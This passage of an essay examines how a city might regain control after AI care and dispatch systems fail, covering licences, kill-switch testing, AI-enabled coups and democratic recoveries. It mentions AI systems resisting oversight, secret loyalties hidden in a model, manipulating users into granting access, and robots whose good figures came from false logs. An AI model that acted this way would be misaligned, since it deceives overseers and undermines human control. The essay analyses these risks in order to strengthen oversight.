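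Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation. If the city's robots earn $1 billion a year, a 7.5% tax would pay for 1,500 more carers at $50,000 each. But the company might move to a city without the tax, and a council that depends on the revenue has a reason to help the company grow. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason people have to evade it.

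Their other measures would strengthen human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and better forecasting. They also suggest AI delegates to argue for a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for her. A frail resident's delegate could object every time dispatch moved her visit. After an emergency, though, residents would need good reasons to trust another AI system.

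Giving voters more power may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could leave a state more exposed to harmful cultural change. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. So people can keep preferences that an AI system helped form even after they switch it off.

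This is not a complete programme. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or a convincing picture of how people would keep their influence alongside highly capable AI.

### Letting the robots back in

The council can use AI for some work without restoring the old arrangement or running everything by hand. Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations treat AI systems somewhat like employees, whom they can promote, demote or dismiss. An AI system would get more responsibility in small, reversible steps. If it did worse than the people it replaced, the organisation would return to the previous step, so the organisation would always need a fallback.

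The city could do this with a separate licence for each service. Each licence would name one official who can suspend the service without the company's consent. The official would need her own inspectors and budget, because otherwise she would be blamed for failures she had no means to prevent.

The licence would also list what the robots may do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, after considering everything each kind of access would let it do. They warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. A care robot should therefore need the official's approval, not just a resident's, before it is allowed to open doors at night.

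Before issuing a licence, the official would have to see the robots stop. If inspectors stop 300 randomly chosen robots and every stop works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops would fail. That could still leave up to 80 of the 8,000 care robots running. The calculation also assumes that stops work as well in a real emergency as in a test, but they might not if the network fails or the system resists oversight.

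The fallback is the hardest condition to meet. Even with half-hour emergency visits, the city's 500 carers could reach only 8,000 residents, half of those who need care. Reaching everyone would take 1,000 carers. The care robots therefore do not meet this condition at first, but withdrawing them would leave thousands of people without help.

The council could give the care robots a one-year provisional licence while it trains 500 more carers. During that year, the existing 500 carers make 4,000 full visits a day and the robots make the other 12,000. Afterwards, the 1,000 carers can make half the visits on ordinary days and visit everyone briefly if the robots stop. Keeping the extra 500 carers costs $25 million a year, or $50 per inhabitant. Parcel robots could get a full licence much sooner, since most parcels can wait.

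Finally, every licence would expire, and the robots could continue only if at least three of the five councillors voted to renew it. Dispatch could no longer keep them running by leaving things unchanged. This works only if the council has enough carers to manage without the robots. Otherwise, it would have to renew the licence on almost any terms.

Letting the licence expire suddenly could also endanger residents. Instead, the number of visits it allows could fall by a tenth each month after its end date. If the robots were making 8,000 visits a day, carers would have to take over 800 daily visits in the first month, which is a normal workload for 100 people.

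### Who regains control

The people who recover the system might not give it back. The company's engineers might be the only people who can repair dispatch, and the company might refuse to restart it without a 20-year contract. Or the emergency commander, who can now decide who gets deliveries and whose door opens, might keep asking the council to renew her powers. Chin and colleagues mention the related danger that a government hands over power to deal with a crisis and creates a worse one.

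Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Soldiers and officials can defeat a coup by refusing to take part, but AI could do their work instead. The researchers are most concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers miss, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They recommend rules against AI helping anyone seize power illegitimately, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies.

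The argument is a forecast, since nobody has taken over a country in this way. It matters for recovery because an emergency leaves very few people with access and expertise. In the city, a disloyal engineer could repair every visible fault and also add an instruction to favour the company whenever dispatch ranks options. Residents would see punctual robots and might think the recovery had succeeded.

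The council could prepare a transfer to accountable government before any emergency. The law could limit how often the council may renew the commander's 72-hour powers and let a court enforce the limit. Two independent teams could build dispatch from its source code and check that the robots run the same version. They would also have to examine how dispatch was trained, because a secret loyalty in an AI model might not be visible in the code.

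Major changes could require three of five keys, held by people appointed by different institutions. If someone has an independent 10% chance of winning over each holder, the chance of winning over at least three is below 1%. This protection depends on who appoints the holders as well as on the number of keys. If the mayor appoints all five, whoever controls the mayor may control every key. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* describes a cynical version of this, in which leaders prevent a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

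The council shouldn't automatically inherit every power that dispatch had, because control over people can be wrong, as Nyholm's objection implies. It needs the power to direct the care service but not to unlock 16,000 homes.

### What democratic recoveries show

Countries that return to democracy after authoritarian rule face some of the same problems. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy worldwide, uses the term "U-turn" for a decline in democracy followed by a linked recovery. According to V-Dem, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down.

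*When autocratization is reversed*, a study in the journal *Democratization*, covers all declines in democracy, including those that began in countries that weren't democracies. It reports that 52% of declines since 1900 ended in U-turns, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years, and that 90% of U-turns restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a European Union summary of V-Dem's work, reports that countries usually stopped and reversed the decline within five years of its start, and credits much of this to safeguards such as independent courts.

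*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) shows that recovery often doesn't last, even though these figures suggest it is common. Among countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back, about 82% of recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years, but nearly 90% of those since then did not. The two later recoveries that did, in Mali and Malawi, had failed by the sixth year. The paper also shows that just over half of all U-turns from 1900 to 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies.

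The two findings are compatible because a country can regain its earlier level of democracy and then lose it again. For a society recovering from a loss of control, the five-year test is more informative than the first good election.

Bianchi and colleagues attribute the relapses partly to people and laws left over from the authoritarian period. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but an allied president and a constitutional court the party had filled with loyalists continued to obstruct reform. A new government can remove such obstacles slowly by following the law, or quickly by breaking it, which weakens the law further. The city might face a similar choice over the company's contract, which the council could renegotiate over several years or ignore.

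New leaders may also keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, promised democratic reform after his predecessor's government had imprisoned him. There were early improvements, but his own government later stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced intrusive cybercrime laws. Bianchi and colleagues add that polarisation and misinformation have made democratic recovery harder everywhere.

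Some recoveries are still under way. In March 2026 V-Dem counted 18 countries becoming more democratic, including Brazil and Poland, according to a press release on idw. I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* cautions that Brazil's classification means the country has begun to reverse a recent decline, not that its institutions have become stronger.

The comparison with AI has serious limits. Authoritarian rulers depend on people who can refuse to work for them, and when the rulers fall, the country still has nurses, engineers and judges who know their jobs. The city's council may have to train those people first. On the other hand, a faulty dispatch system has no party or voters to bring it back. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how likely recovery from AI control would be. They support acting early and giving up emergency powers soon, although some countries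 may have recovered fast because their declines were milder.

### Whether people can and should take back control

Some people think recovery is impossible once the loss of control is complete. They can point to the terminal state that Moon and Boudreaux describe. If AI systems controlled that state, people could return from it only with the systems' agreement. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people may lose the usual means of correcting a mistake. In the training example, a city with no carers and no outside help never regains any carers.

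This argument is sound for a complete loss of control, but mostly because "complete" already rules out the ways of recovering. Real losses may be partial. In the sixth year, the city has lost control of its care service but still has 500 carers, a working court and neighbours who can help. People in the middle of a loss also can't easily tell whether they can still recover, and may give up if they wrongly conclude that they can't. The argument is much stronger for a worldwide loss, because there would be no outsiders who had kept the skills.

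A second position is that people can recover as long as they keep skills, resources and ways to coordinate. The evidence for this is better, though none of it comes from a society run by AI. Ukraine's crews restored power by hand, and Klarna could hire people again. But having the means to recover once doesn't prevent a relapse. The city dismissed its carers because they seemed too expensive, and they will cost just as much after the emergency. Unless the licences or the law require a reserve, a later council could repeat every cut. Competition between cities would add to the pressure to cut. This position is therefore only convincing if recovery also changes the incentives that caused the loss of control.

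Others would leave the system in charge wherever it governs better than people do. Suppose robots miss 1% of visits and human carers miss 3%. An all-human service would then miss 320 more visits a day. It would also cost $75 million a year more than the 500 carers do. It would be hard to defend self-government to a resident left in bed because a carer missed a visit. Some people go much further and would accept AI as humanity's successor, a view that Chin and colleagues say has been gaining momentum.

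One reply draws on Boudreaux, who calls agency the capacity that "lets us set and pursue every other value". Residents who give up agency for punctual visits may be unable to change anything when they later want more company or privacy. Someone also has to decide what counts as governing better. In the sixth year, the robots' excellent figures came from false logs.

But this reply doesn't require people to do every job themselves. If independent checks confirm that the robots give better care, the council can let them make most of the visits, as long as residents can still change the service's goals and end the arrangement. Ending it is a real option only if the council keeps enough human carers. Voters might knowingly decide to pay for fewer, but that could leave later residents without a choice.
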